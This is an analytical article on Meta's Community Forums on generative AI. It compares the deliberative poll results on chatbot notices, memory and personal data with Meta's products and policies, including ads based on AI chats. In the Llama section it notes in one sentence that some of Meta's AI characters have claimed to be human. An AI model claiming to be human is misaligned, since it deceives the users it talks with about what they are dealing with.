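# Whether Meta acted on its Community Forum results on generative AI

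## What the forums were and what their results can show

Since 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has sponsored public deliberations called Community Forums on how its products and policies should work. People from selected countries read about a question, discuss it online in small groups, question experts, and answer a survey before and after. The first forums, in 2022, dealt with climate misinformation and with bullying in the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality worlds. Since 2023 the main subject has been generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions.

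Meta has asked participants in three forums how generative AI should behave. It lists the forums' dates and sizes on its Transparency Center, the website where it says it reports what it did with the results.

| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for how chatbots deal with users |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How proactive, personal and human-like AI agents should be |
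| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | What people should use AI agents for, and under what controls |

Meta held the 2024 forum in five new countries because it wanted to hear from the Global South, and it also wanted to move from general principles to specific trade-offs, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta in the 2025 forum, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. In the same month, Meta held a separate forum on AI glasses, for which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported the views of 319 Americans.

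### How a Deliberative Poll works

All three forums used Deliberative Polling. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, developed the method in the late 1980s. A Deliberative Poll surveys a representative sample, gives its members information and time to debate, and then surveys them again. An ordinary poll, by contrast, often records what people say about a subject they have never considered. Organizers have used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Democracy Technologies, a publication that sent an observer to the 2023 forum, called Meta the first private company to initiate such a poll about its own products.

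For the 2023 forum the work began with YouGov, a polling company whose panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys. As Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report, YouGov interviewed about 16,300 adults in the four countries, of whom 5,476 expressed interest in an online discussion. The organizers invited 3,974 of these people and kept another 1,502 as a control group, who would answer both surveys without deliberating. In the end 1,545 took part, which is 39% of those invited and about 9% of those first interviewed. The final control group numbered 1,108. The target had been 200 participants per country, so turnout was nearly double the plan. (Democracy Technologies put attendance at "over 800", close to the target but well short of the final count.)

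Participants received a briefing pack of about 50 pages on how chatbots work and what the forum would discuss. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research firm whose work on the forum Meta sponsored, developed the educational materials, and an advisory committee vetted them. The agenda consisted of 38 proposals, which were policy statements for participants to discuss and rate, each with arguments for and against. One read, "AI chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default."

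The discussions took place over the weekend of 28 and 29 October 2023, in two sessions of roughly three hours. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* counts 166 groups of about ten people. Participants in each country deliberated separately in their own language. Stanford's online platform chaired the groups in place of a human. It managed the speaking queue, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened when someone was uncivil. The observer from Democracy Technologies noticed that many speakers did not realize they could give up the rest of a turn, so groups sat in silence until the clock ran out. Some people also kept their cameras off and contributed nothing despite repeated prompts. The observer still saw enough substantive discussion to think the format had a future.

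Near the end of each session, the groups drafted questions and voted on which to send to a panel of six experts, who answered them in front of all the participants. The second survey followed. People rated most proposals on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support).

The control group makes it possible to separate the effect of deliberating from anything else that moved opinion in those weeks. The calculation is a difference in differences:

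effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

The largest effect in Germany was on the proposal that chatbots should draw mainly on sources from the user's own national organizations. Participants' average score rose by about 0.48 points while the control group's fell by 0.53, so more than half of the 1.01-point effect comes from a decline among people who took no part. The two groups had also started 0.7 points apart, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Taken together, though, the changes across the four countries are more than noise. Chang and colleagues compared 36 items in each country, and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce about seven significant results. They found 30, with eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States.

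The control group cannot show whether the participants resembled the public, because its members had also volunteered for a discussion about chatbots. YouGov weighted both groups to match each country's population on age, gender and education, so Chang and colleagues treat the results as valid for each country as a whole. This weighting does not correct for interest in the subject, and about 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar before the event in autumn 2023. The four samples are also independent, so the 2023 forum is effectively four national polls, and an average across them would not describe any actual population.

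### Who chose the countries and the questions

Meta selected the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. Its generative AI and governance teams set the discussion topics with the Stanford lab, according to Democracy Technologies. Meta says it looks for topics that are significant, difficult, and broad enough that the possible solutions would affect a whole category of governance rather than a single product.

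These choices limit what the results can show about Meta. The 2023 agenda covered twelve questions, including which sources a chatbot should draw on, whether it may give offence and how human it should seem. None was about advertising or use by children, and the sample contained only adults. The proposals refer to "AI chatbots" in general, so someone has to interpret each result before applying it to a particular Meta product, and in practice Meta does this itself.

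Canning Malkin, a researcher and co-founder of a network that studies global citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments routinely limit what a deliberation can do before anyone has picked the participants or the experts. The publication thought private sponsorship made the problem even harder. The Stanford lab's role and the vetting of the briefing materials offer some protection against slanted information, but less against the omission of an awkward question, because the sponsor helps set the agenda.

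### One result in full: how often should a chatbot say it is a bot?

One of the simplest questions in 2023 asked how often a chatbot should tell users that they are dealing with a bot, with four answers to choose from. The table gives the rounded percentage of participants who chose each answer before and after deliberation. The few remaining participants did not know.

| Notice | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
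|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every reply | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| Periodically, for example every few questions | 19 → 22 | 27 → 35 | 29 → 43 | 27 → 37 |
| At first registration | 37 → 43 | 47 → 49 | 39 → 45 | 30 → 39 |
| Unnecessary | 12 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 6 → 3 |

No answer won a majority in any country. After deliberation, notice at first registration was the most popular option everywhere, with 39 to 49% support, while periodic notice drew 22 to 43%. Only 3 to 5% wanted no notice at all. Deliberation changed support most for the strictest option, a notice with every reply. Americans had initially preferred this option, but it lost close to half its support in the United States and Germany, and nearly three quarters in Spain.

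A designer could safely conclude from this that a chatbot should tell users it is a bot. A reminder in every reply also looks like a poor choice, at least outside Brazil. The results don't show whether notice at registration or periodic notice is better. In Spain and the United States, registration led by about two points, with around 400 people in each sample, and a gap that small could easily be due to who happened to take part.

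The ranking also depends on how one groups the answers. The survey offered two options for repeated notices but only one for a single notice. Combined, the two repeated-notice options reach 56% in the United States and 47 to 49% in the other three countries, ahead of a single notice at registration everywhere except Germany. Both rankings are accurate, so the results can be quoted for or against a one-time notice. The survey did not offer a permanent on-screen label, which is a common way to address the same concern.

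Chang and colleagues also average the answers to the question in each country and find that deliberation shifted the average significantly in Spain and the United States. The percentages are a better guide than these averages, which can be reproduced only by scoring the four answers from 1 to 4 and "don't know" as 5. That scoring treats "don't know" as one step beyond wanting no notice.

Participants rated most other proposals separately, so they could support several at once. After deliberation, majorities in all four countries approved of chatbots drawing on peer-reviewed science and major press outlets, on global bodies such as the World Health Organization, and on the user's national organizations. These ratings show which sources people find acceptable, but not which should prevail when two disagree.

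### What the three forums have in common

Across all three forums, participants tended to accept useful features on condition that users know about them and can control them. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) draws this conclusion for Meta from the 2023 results on memory and human-like chatbots. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports the same preference for transparency and active choice in 2024. In 2025, participants were more willing to let agents handle sensitive tasks if the user had to give final approval. The wording of the questions contributed to this pattern. Several of the 2023 proposals came in versions with and without the phrase "if the user is informed", and survey respondents can endorse a safeguard without giving anything up. The preference is probably real, but it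 is so general that many different designs would satisfy it.

### Match and influence

Because of that generality, two claims about Meta need separate evidence. A product or policy *matches* a forum result if it agrees with it, whatever the reason. A forum result has *influence* if Meta would have decided differently without it. Anyone can check for a match by comparing the product or policy with the survey, but checking for influence requires knowing what Meta would have done without the forum.

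A product can match a forum's results without having been influenced by them. For example, a chatbot that tells each new user once that it is an AI matches the most popular single answer of 2023, but the company's lawyers may have insisted on the notice, a competitor may already have had one, or the designers may have chosen it before the forum met. Meta itself describes the forums as one input among several. Broxmeyer wrote that they complement what the company hears from experts, academics and other stakeholders, and that the findings "can help plan for future work". Meta's announcement of the 2023 forum, *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), was similarly noncommittal, describing principles that "could then help inform our systems".

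Evidence of influence would have to be more specific. A dated record of a decision still open when the results arrived would help, especially if it showed which option Meta had favoured until then and that the results changed its mind. A public statement from Meta tying a particular change to a particular finding is weaker evidence, since Meta has an interest in the answer, but outsiders can at least test it. Meta has made one such statement about its 2022 metaverse forum, which it credits with a direct role in adding a moderation tool called mute assist. Democracy Technologies noted at the time of the 2023 forum that there was no advance agreement on any specific follow-up, so outsiders have no list of commitments to compare with what happened later.

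A forum result can also influence a company without the product matching it. The result might persuade the company to add a control it had not planned, yet the product could still fall short of what participants asked for. A mismatch therefore does not prove that Meta ignored a result, but it does show that the result did not determine the decision. Where opinion was as lopsided as it was on giving users no notice at all, that is a firmer finding than any match can provide.

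## What Meta promised, what it says it did, and why outsiders doubt it

Meta has promised to publish and consider the results of its forums, and has twice promised to explain what it did with them, but it has never promised to do what a forum recommends. Because Meta and the participants did not agree on any follow-up in advance, these looser promises are the main standard outsiders can hold the company to.

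### The promises, from 2022 to 2025

Meta made its earliest and firmest promise in November 2022, when Brent Harris, its vice president for governance, announced the forums shortly before the one on the metaverse. Harris (2022), in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums*, described the participants' recommendations as non-binding, but wrote that Meta would release the results "along with a response and an explanation of any actions we’ll take". The word "any" left Meta free to take no action, but outsiders could still check whether it had published a response.

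Meta was less definite about generative AI. In June 2023, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, announced the first forum on the subject. He committed Meta to releasing the findings for other companies and academics to use. But he wrote only that the principles "could" help inform Meta's own systems, and did not repeat Harris's promise of a response.

Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, sounded firmer after the forum, telling Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real." But in the same sentence, Rose said Meta was still working out how best to bring such input into its system. The commitment was to consulting the public in general, and Rose did not say what Meta would do with this forum's results.

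Jennifer Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, released those results in April 2024, about five months after the forum. She wrote that Meta's teams "have been reviewing these findings" but did not name any product that had changed. Her one concrete commitment was to hold a similar forum in other parts of the world, which Meta did that October.

In April 2025, when the results of that next forum came out, Meta and its partner, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, made further promises. The lab wrote that the two had heard "important feedback from stakeholders" and would change the program in response. Meta would disclose more on its Transparency Center about how it was using results, with updates throughout the year. The lab would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and Meta's response. Meta would also support a consortium of independent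 researchers, whose work would lead to an academic conference later in 2025. These promises all concern reporting. Meta had accepted that it owed people a better account of what happened to the results, but it still did not promise to respond to particular ones.

### Meta's account of the 2023 forum

Meta's fullest claim of impact concerns the 2023 forum on chatbots. In Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026, the company credits the results with shaping "some of the most foundational choices to date" in its generative AI products. It gives four examples:

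- Participants wanted transparency and control over personalization, which "guided" features such as user notifications.
- Their support for letting chatbots use past conversations informed Meta's strategy on memory.
- The forum helped a team of design and product experts choose a more neutral experience as the starting default for AI agents.
- Participants' concern for vulnerable users informed product strategy.

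The claim about the neutral default is the most informative, because Meta identifies a decision and the kind of people who made it. Meta does not say when they made it, which agents it applies to, or what default they would otherwise have chosen. The other three claims are vaguer, and Meta names no notification that exists because of the forum.

Meta also describes one of the findings more strongly than it used to. In April 2024 Broxmeyer wrote that "a majority" of participants believed chatbots should be able to use past conversations if people were informed. Meta now calls the same finding "an overwhelming consensus".

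Meta has a good argument for the vagueness. It says it deliberately asked about values because generative AI changes so fast that an answer about one feature would soon be out of date. An answer about values can guide many decisions over several years, and Meta says it will keep the 2023 feedback and weigh it alongside feedback from later forums. If its designers learned from the forum that users should know when a chatbot draws on old conversations, they might apply that principle in dozens of meetings without mentioning the forum. An outsider who looked for one product change per finding would then miss most of the forum's influence.

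However, outsiders can't tell this kind of influence from no influence. Meta could reduce the doubt fairly easily by describing one option that its designers had favored and then dropped because of the forum. It has not done so for any of the four examples.

### The two forums of 2022

Meta gave a more detailed answer after its first and smallest experiment. In 2022 it worked with the Behavioural Insights Team on three online assemblies with more than 250 Facebook users from five countries. Participants spent three days discussing posts about climate change that mislead without making a claim that fact-checkers can disprove. They then voted on whether Meta should inform users about such posts, reduce their spread, prohibit them or do nothing. All three assemblies put informing users first, and participants generally opposed reducing the posts' spread.

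BIT asked Meta what it would do with these lessons and published the reply. Meta listed its work with climate communication researchers, a new tool called Climate Info Finder for adding trusted information to comment threads, continued support for its Climate Science Center, and a webpage explaining its approach. All four fit the participants' first choice. But Meta described them as part of "ongoing efforts", and at least the Climate Science Center already existed, so the list is only weak evidence that the participants influenced Meta. BIT also found that most participants wanted Meta to use similar processes for other decisions, provided it acted on what users told it.

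The metaverse forum that December was far larger, with more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. Meta makes its most specific claim of influence about this forum, saying in its overview of the forums that it played a "direct role" in the addition of mute assist to Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual-reality platform. Mute assist detects speech automatically. According to Meta's release notes for a test of the tool, users choose a comfort level of off, low, medium or high, and the tool then either mutes other people's expletives or brings up a quick button for muting the speaker. The notes don't mention the forum, but this is weak evidence against Meta's claim because release notes rarely explain where a feature came from.

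It is harder to see which result led to the tool. The forum focused on members-only spaces, and participants rated 56 proposals about what platform owners should do there and in public spaces. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* gives the main results, and the table shows some of those on members-only spaces.

| Proposal for members-only spaces | Support before | Support after |
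|---|---|---|
| Platform owners should have access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
| Where bullying is repeated, users should get a notice on entering | 76% | 85% |
| Where bullying is repeated, creators should take a moderation course | 67% | 78% |
| Where bullying is repeated, the platform should remove the space | 39% | 43% |

Mute assist does none of these things. Meta describes it as working in public worlds and dealing with individual remarks, not with the creators of spaces where bullying keeps happening. The tool may have grown out of participants' strong support for a protective role for platforms in public spaces, but Meta has not said which finding led to it. Meta also does not say on its forum pages what became of the entry notice or the moderation course, which had more support than most of the proposals that Stanford highlighted. On its separate metaverse forum page, Meta calls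 the forum a pilot that helped to "establish proof of concept" and mentions no action, not even mute assist.

The "direct role" claim still deserves some weight, because it refers to a real tool and Meta could have chosen the safer word "informed". But Meta's own statement is the only evidence for it, and one tool is a small result from 56 proposals.

### Why outsiders doubt the commitment

Harris had promised a response to the metaverse results, which Stanford published in June 2023, six months after the forum. Meta's announcement that day praised the "valuable insights" it had gained and said that the method had worked on a global scale, but described no action. Aviv Ovadya, who had followed the forum as an embedded observer, wrote in WIRED the next month that Meta had not yet explained what it would do with the results, and asked for a response by a fixed date. In an extract in the Berkman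 Klein Center's *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It’s Turning to AI*, Ovadya called the process "ambitious" and noted Meta's public commitment to repeat it for generative AI. Ovadya thought the method worth using, and a deadline would have been a small burden on Meta. The company would have had to say something, even if only that it had decided against a proposal.

Four months later Meta held the generative AI forum without such a deadline. The observer from Democracy Technologies found participants largely enthusiastic, but some did not understand why Meta was consulting them or what would happen to the results. The observer visited only a few of the 166 groups, so it is unclear how common this confusion was. It was reasonable, though, because Meta planned to review the results before deciding what to do.

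Governments that hold deliberations often promise little more than Meta did. They commonly agree to "consider" the recommendations, and Democracy Technologies acknowledged that several such exercises have led to little or nothing. But voters can punish a government that ignores its own consultation, and they have no similar power over a company. The publication therefore suggested that Meta commit to a specific form of response before each forum. Rose did not take up the suggestion, but called the concern "a fair question" and said it was "totally understandable" that people wanted to see whether a company was truly committed to using the results.

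Canning Malkin's objection is more fundamental, because better follow-up would not answer it. The researcher sees agenda-setting as a question of who ultimately holds power and how they want that power to be seen. Malkin was talking mainly about public bodies, but if the point holds for Meta, the company could act on every result from 2023 and still have given the public no say in the most sensitive decisions about its chatbots, such as those on advertising and children.

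By September 2025, one of Meta's own partners was making part of this case. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Alice Siu (2025), associate director of the Stanford lab that runs the forums, wrote that recent reporting on Meta's internal AI guidelines was a reminder that small groups often decide how AI behaves "behind closed doors". She presented the Community Forums as a promising example of public input, but concluded that "voluntary experiments aren’t enough" and called on policymakers to create incentives for deliberation. Although Siu has a professional interest in promoting deliberation, she did not cite any decision changed by either of the two forums on generative AI held by then.

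### What Meta owes its Oversight Board

Meta already has to respond to an outside body, the Oversight Board, which it set up in 2020 to review its content decisions. It funds the Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the Board's wider recommendations but must respond to them publicly.

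Meta's human rights report for 2025 shows the difference. Meta (2026) says that the Board recommended giving users more detail about content decisions, and that Meta responded by making its notifications more specific when it restricts a post after a government reports it under local law. It also reports that between early 2024 and early 2025, notification rates for eligible enforcement of its content rules rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and the rate for posts restricted under local law reached about 100%. Readers can trace the recommendation to a change and then to figures, although Meta supplies all three.

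In the same report, Meta mentions the Community Forums only briefly, as part of the "wide-ranging engagements and consultations" that informed its work on AI. It does not connect the forums to any decision.

Meta could fairly attribute part of the gap to the two bodies' different jobs. The Board often deals with a single post or rule, where a response is easy to trace, whereas a forum produces opinions about broad principles. But this does not explain the whole gap, because the Board's recommendations are also non-binding and often concern general policy, and Meta still reports on them one by one.

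A duty to answer is also useful when Meta rejects a recommendation. The Board recommended that Meta suspend the account of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, over videos in which he threatened his opponents with violence. Meta refused, and critics were able to object because both the recommendation and the refusal were public. If Meta has rejected a forum result, people outside the company might not know. This makes it hard to accept the claim in Meta's *Governance Innovation* that the forums "place more control in the hands of users". The forums let selected users advise Meta, which then decides for itself and need not explain why.

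### Did Meta keep the April 2025 pledge?

Meta has kept its promise of disclosure only to a limited extent. It maintains a page for each forum and has updated these pages, most recently in June 2026. The table lists what Meta has made public about its use of each set of results, including its reply to BIT on the climate pilot.

| Forum | Reported use of the results | Change named |
|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | Lessons fed into ongoing climate information work | Climate Info Finder and a webpage, among others |
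| Metaverse, 2022 | "Direct role" in one tool | Mute assist |
| Generative AI, 2023 | Shaped notifications, memory, agents' default and care for vulnerable users | More neutral default, with no product or date |
| Generative AI, 2024 | None | None |
| AI agents, 2025 | None | None |
| Wearables, 2025 | Product teams receive briefings | None |

The gap is most telling for 2024, because Meta made its pledge when it released those results. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated 17 months after the event, reports that participants supported personalized and culturally tailored agents. It then turns to Meta's ambitions for "personal superintelligence" and calls the consultation an important step toward understanding people's views. It presents the results as support for a direction Meta wants to take, but names no change Meta made because of them. It also omits one of the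 main findings Stanford listed, that participants favored human-like agents able to respond to emotional cues.

Meta may still be working through the 2025 forums, which are recent. For the one on AI agents, Meta lists findings on consent, transparency and cultural tailoring and hopes the event will serve as a "blueprint" for the industry. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* goes slightly further by establishing that the results reach the people who build the products. Meta added this forum to its overview between March and June 2026 but gave no new example of impact, so mute assist, from the 2022 forum, was still the only product named there. Meta also doesn't date any of its claims about the 2023 forum, so readers can't tell what it has disclosed since making the pledge.

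Neither Meta nor Stanford appears to have published an account of the promised calls with participants. The calls may still have taken place, since private conversations don't always leave a public record. There is no obvious public record of the academic conference either, which is more surprising because conferences normally publish a program.

Support for outside research has the clearest results, since researchers are using the data. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) draws on the 2022 and 2023 forums to study how opinions mix when people deliberate. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses the answers of 393 Americans from the 2023 forum, along with other Deliberative Polls, to compare how language models and deliberation influence people's views. It is unclear whether Meta's consortium was involved in either paper. Both treat the forums as a source of data about opinion, and such research can succeed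 without anyone learning what Meta did with the results.

### Did taking part change people's trust in Meta?

One outside study, *Rebuilding Trust*, examined whether the 2023 forum changed participants' trust in other people and in Meta, which had paid for the event. Kim, Dale and Tsoir presented it at the 2025 conference of the World Association for Public Opinion Research. They compared participants with the control group, using the same difference-in-differences method as the main analysis, and also looked at which social groups were more trusting. Their abstract gives no results, so whether the forum raised or lowered trust in Meta remains an open question.

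The closest published figures come from the metaverse forum. When it ended, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously, and 82% would recommend the event to Meta as a way to make decisions. The Stanford lab reports no earlier figure for either, so these percentages do not show that deliberating increased trust. Participants also answered before Meta had responded to anything they said. Surveying the same people today, after telling them what became of their proposals, would be a much better test.

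## Notices, memory and personal data: do the products match the results?

Meta says the 2023 forum guided its notifications and its approach to chatbot memory. These features are fairly easy to compare with the forum's results, because participants rated specific proposals on personal data and Meta has described how its products use such data. The table gives the percentage in favor of each proposal after deliberation, from the results Chang and colleagues published.

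| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| use past conversations if the user is informed | 78 | 74 | 84 | 75 |
| use them if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| use other data, such as the user's online activity | 65 | 32 | 59 | 43 |
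| use such data with the user's permission | 83 | 58 | 80 | 71 |
| prioritize standardized responses that do not rely on user data | 61 | 57 | 57 | 65 |

Support for chatbot memory was 40 to 50 points higher when the proposal included informing the user. Letting users see and delete the history added only 3 to 7 points more. People were warier of chatbots using their online activity, especially in Germany, where only 58% supported it even with the user's permission.

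Chang and colleagues conclude that participants wanted this kind of personalization to require users' permission rather than be on by default. That fits the results from Germany and the United States, where standardized responses were far more popular than a proposal to use online activity that didn't mention permission. In Brazil and Spain the two proposals were about equally popular, so the evidence there is weaker. The survey results also don't show whether participants thought a chatbot must ask first or only give users a chance to refuse.

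Participants in the 2024 forum preferred to actively choose how AI agents remember past behavior and preferences, rather than have a default setting or be asked only once, according to Stanford CDDRL. They also wanted reminders that agents could personalize their experience.

### How Meta summarized the results

In April 2024 Broxmeyer wrote that agreement with informed memory "rose as a result of the deliberations". It rose from 73 to 84% in Spain and from 67 to 75% in the United States, but fell from 77 to 74% in Germany and by less than half a point in Brazil. On the 0-to-10 scale, only the Spanish change was statistically significant. Broxmeyer may have meant the simple average of the four countries, which rose by about four points, but these were four separate polls. Agreement did rise in all four countries for the version that let users see and delete their history.

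Meta's summary of the 2024 forum also leaves out the more demanding option. It reports support for agents that remember conversations "as long as transparency and user controls are in place", which is slightly stricter than the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's "especially if". But a delete button counts as a user control without giving people an active choice about whether the agent remembers them in the first place.

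### What Meta AI remembers

Meta began rolling out memory for Meta AI at the end of 2024, in one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. It announced a wider launch in the United States and Canada in January 2025. According to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025), users can tell Meta AI to remember something, and it also picks up details by itself. If someone turns down a suggested omelette because they are vegan, Meta AI can take that into account when it suggests recipes later. It does not save details from group chats.

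The Meta AI app and website show "Memory updated" after a user's message whenever the assistant saves a detail. According to a Meta help page, tapping those words opens a list of everything the assistant has saved. Users can delete details in their settings or tell the assistant to forget them, but Meta warns that the assistant may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has discussed it recently. If a user has linked accounts in Accounts Center, Meta's hub for shared settings, those accounts also share memories.

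This matches the most popular memory proposal of 2023 well. Users get a notice about each saved detail and can inspect and remove it. The notice comes after the detail is saved, but the proposal did not specify when to inform users.

Meta AI matches the 2024 result poorly. It saves details automatically and leaves users to remove the ones they don't want, which is close to the default that participants liked less. It may need an explicit request before saving details on certain topics, which is similar to the active choice participants preferred. The rollout started so soon after the October 2024 forum that Meta may have settled the original design beforehand. But the separate Meta AI app, released in April 2025, the same month as the forum's results, also saves details automatically.

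### Data from outside the chat

The January 2025 update also let Meta AI draw on data from Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, a user asks for something fun to do with the family, and the assistant suggests a country music show. It bases this on the home location in the user's Facebook profile, the reels the user has watched, and its memory that the user has a partner and two children. Meta's announcement does not describe any step where the user agrees to this use of their data.

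The United States was one of the two launch countries, and only 43% of American participants had supported the use of online activity when the proposal did not mention permission. Participants are unlikely to have counted accepting Meta's terms as permission, because nearly every online service has terms, and the proposals with and without permission would then have been almost identical. This is probably a mismatch, but participants may have taken "online activity" to mean browsing elsewhere on the web rather than activity on Meta's own apps.

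That doubt applies less to a change Meta announced in June 2026. Businesses already told Meta about people's activity on their sites, such as purchases and games played, and Meta used this data to choose ads. Starting in July, it would also use the data to personalize AI responses and feeds in the United States and some other countries. Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) describes a setting that lets users refuse. If a user has turned it off on one account, Meta applies that choice to all linked accounts, according to its *Settings you can manage across your accounts in an Accounts Center*.

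Meta also withdrew an older setting that let people disconnect this activity from their accounts. The remaining setting controls only what Meta does with the data. Turning it off does not stop businesses from sending the data, as Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses* points out. The private chat modes that Meta offers for some AI conversations do not stop businesses from sending it either, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses*.

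The product partly matches the result. Users can stop outside data from shaping the chatbot's replies, which is more than the January 2025 announcement offered for Facebook and Instagram data. But they have to find a setting and turn it off, whereas "with the permission of the user" would ordinarily mean that Meta asks first.

### Ads based on AI chats

In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI products to choose the ads, posts and reels they see. Someone who chats about hiking might get ads for hiking boots. Meta (2025) said it would notify users by email and in its apps from 7 October, and the change took effect on 16 December. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would not use earlier conversations and that the policy would not apply at first in the United Kingdom, the European Union or South Korea.

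Elsewhere, users could not opt out, as Meta confirmed to Hersey and Figueiredo (2025) for *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*. They could still adjust their ad preferences to change which ads they saw, but this did not keep their chats out of the system. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation or several other sensitive subjects to show ads, but it did not make the same promise about posts and reels.

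Fortune noted that users had to stop using Meta AI to completely avoid ads based on their chats. Even then, the assistant can still receive their information from other people. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* reports that the revised privacy policy also covers what others tell Meta's AI about a user.

EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, objected to the plan in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. EPIC criticized Meta for acting "without even a basic opt-out mechanism" and argued that the plan conflicted with a privacy order the FTC had obtained against the company in 2020.

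This policy probably conflicts with what forum participants wanted, though this is an inference, since no proposal mentioned advertising. Participants rated the use of past conversations "to offer the best user experience" and the use of online activity to personalize a chatbot's interactions. Meta could argue that it met the main condition for memory, since it told users weeks in advance. However, people who agree that a chatbot may remember their diet to suggest better recipes have not agreed that it may help a food company reach them. Participants also cared about permission when the data would only improve the replies they received, and they would probably care at least as much when advertisers benefited.

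### The public feed of chats

The Meta AI app launched with a public feed called Discover, where users could post their conversations with the assistant. Users had to tap a share button to post, but by June 2025 some people had published personal questions, apparently without realizing it. In some cases, their usernames and profile photos led back to their social media accounts. *Meta won’t allow users to opt out of targeted ads* quotes Business Insider, which called it "a huge privacy headache".

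Meta then added a warning that users see before they post. That September, it introduced Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, in the same app. Users can now delete all their prompts or make them all visible only to themselves.

The forum did not ask about publishing chats, so the feed neither matches nor contradicts its results. The episode is still relevant to interpreting the results on memory, because some users evidently did not understand the choice the feed gave them. If "informed" means that users know what happens to their conversations, the original design fell short and the warning was an improvement. The first version might have passed if the information only had to be somewhere on the screen.

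### The Llama usage policies

Meta also sets rules for outside developers who build on Llama, its family of downloadable AI models. In July 2023, Meta published a usage policy for Llama 2 that prohibited developers from presenting the model's outputs as human-generated. This matches the forum's finding that very few people thought a chatbot did not need to identify itself. But Meta made the rule three months before the forum, so the forum cannot have caused it. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, held days after the forum, Meta (2023) described Llama 2 and its guide to responsible use as already released.

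Later policies, including those for Llama 3 and Llama 4, kept the rule. The main changes were about other matters. In September 2024, for example, the Llama 3.2 policy denied individuals and companies based in the European Union the rights to models that process images. None of these policies cites the Community Forums.

Meta's policy only partly matches the forum's results. It bars developers from passing off outputs as human, but does not require them to tell users about the bot at registration or at intervals, which most participants wanted. It also does not cover Meta's own AI characters, some of which have claimed to be human.

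### Other explanations for the notices and controls

Meta's claim about notifications fits the timeline. The memory notice and the October 2025 messages about ads both came after the forum, so the results could have influenced them. But the notices Meta may be referring to all have other explanations.

Privacy law is the clearest of these. In 2024 Meta told Europeans how it would use their public posts to develop its AI, and its *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* links these notices to the region's privacy laws. In the United States, the 2020 FTC order requires an independent assessment of Meta's privacy program every two years and a privacy review report every quarter, as the Center for Digital Democracy (2025) points out. A company under such supervision has good reason to notify users before it changes how it uses their conversations. Disclosure laws also give Meta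 a reason to tell users when they are talking to a bot. California has restricted deceptive bots in sales and elections since 2019, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to make clear that their chatbots are AI.

Competition is at least as plausible an explanation for Meta AI's memory feature as the forum results. Silicon Republic's *Meta AI can now remember details from your chats* (2025) observed at the launch that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT already had memory. In April 2024, the month Meta published the forum results, ChatGPT was already showing users a "Memory updated" notice, and Meta later used the same words. Meta could have copied the notice and the list of saved details from OpenAI without consulting anyone.

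The forum may still have contributed. Cases where its results conflicted with other pressures are more revealing. The 2024 participants wanted an active choice about memory, but Meta kept automatic saving, which ChatGPT also used. An opt-out from ads based on chats would have respected the preference for permission, but Meta, which gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising according to Fortune, did not offer one.

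The 2026 change followed a similar geographic pattern. Brazilian participants were the most willing to let chatbots use their online activity, with 65% in favor even when the proposal did not mention permission. Yet a Meta spokesperson listed Brazil among the places where the company would not at first use data from other businesses to personalize AI responses, along with Europe, the United Kingdom, South Africa, Turkey and Nigeria. The United States, where 43% had been in favor, was in the first group to get the change. The forum did not ask where Meta should launch anything, so the rollout did not go against any recommendation. But Brazil and the European Union have general data protection laws, while the United States has no comparable federal law, and the rollout matches that legal difference much better than it matches the forum results.

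Meta's newest terms, which let it use more of people's data for AI, make the same distinction. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reports that people in the EU and the UK can object to some of these uses "for now".

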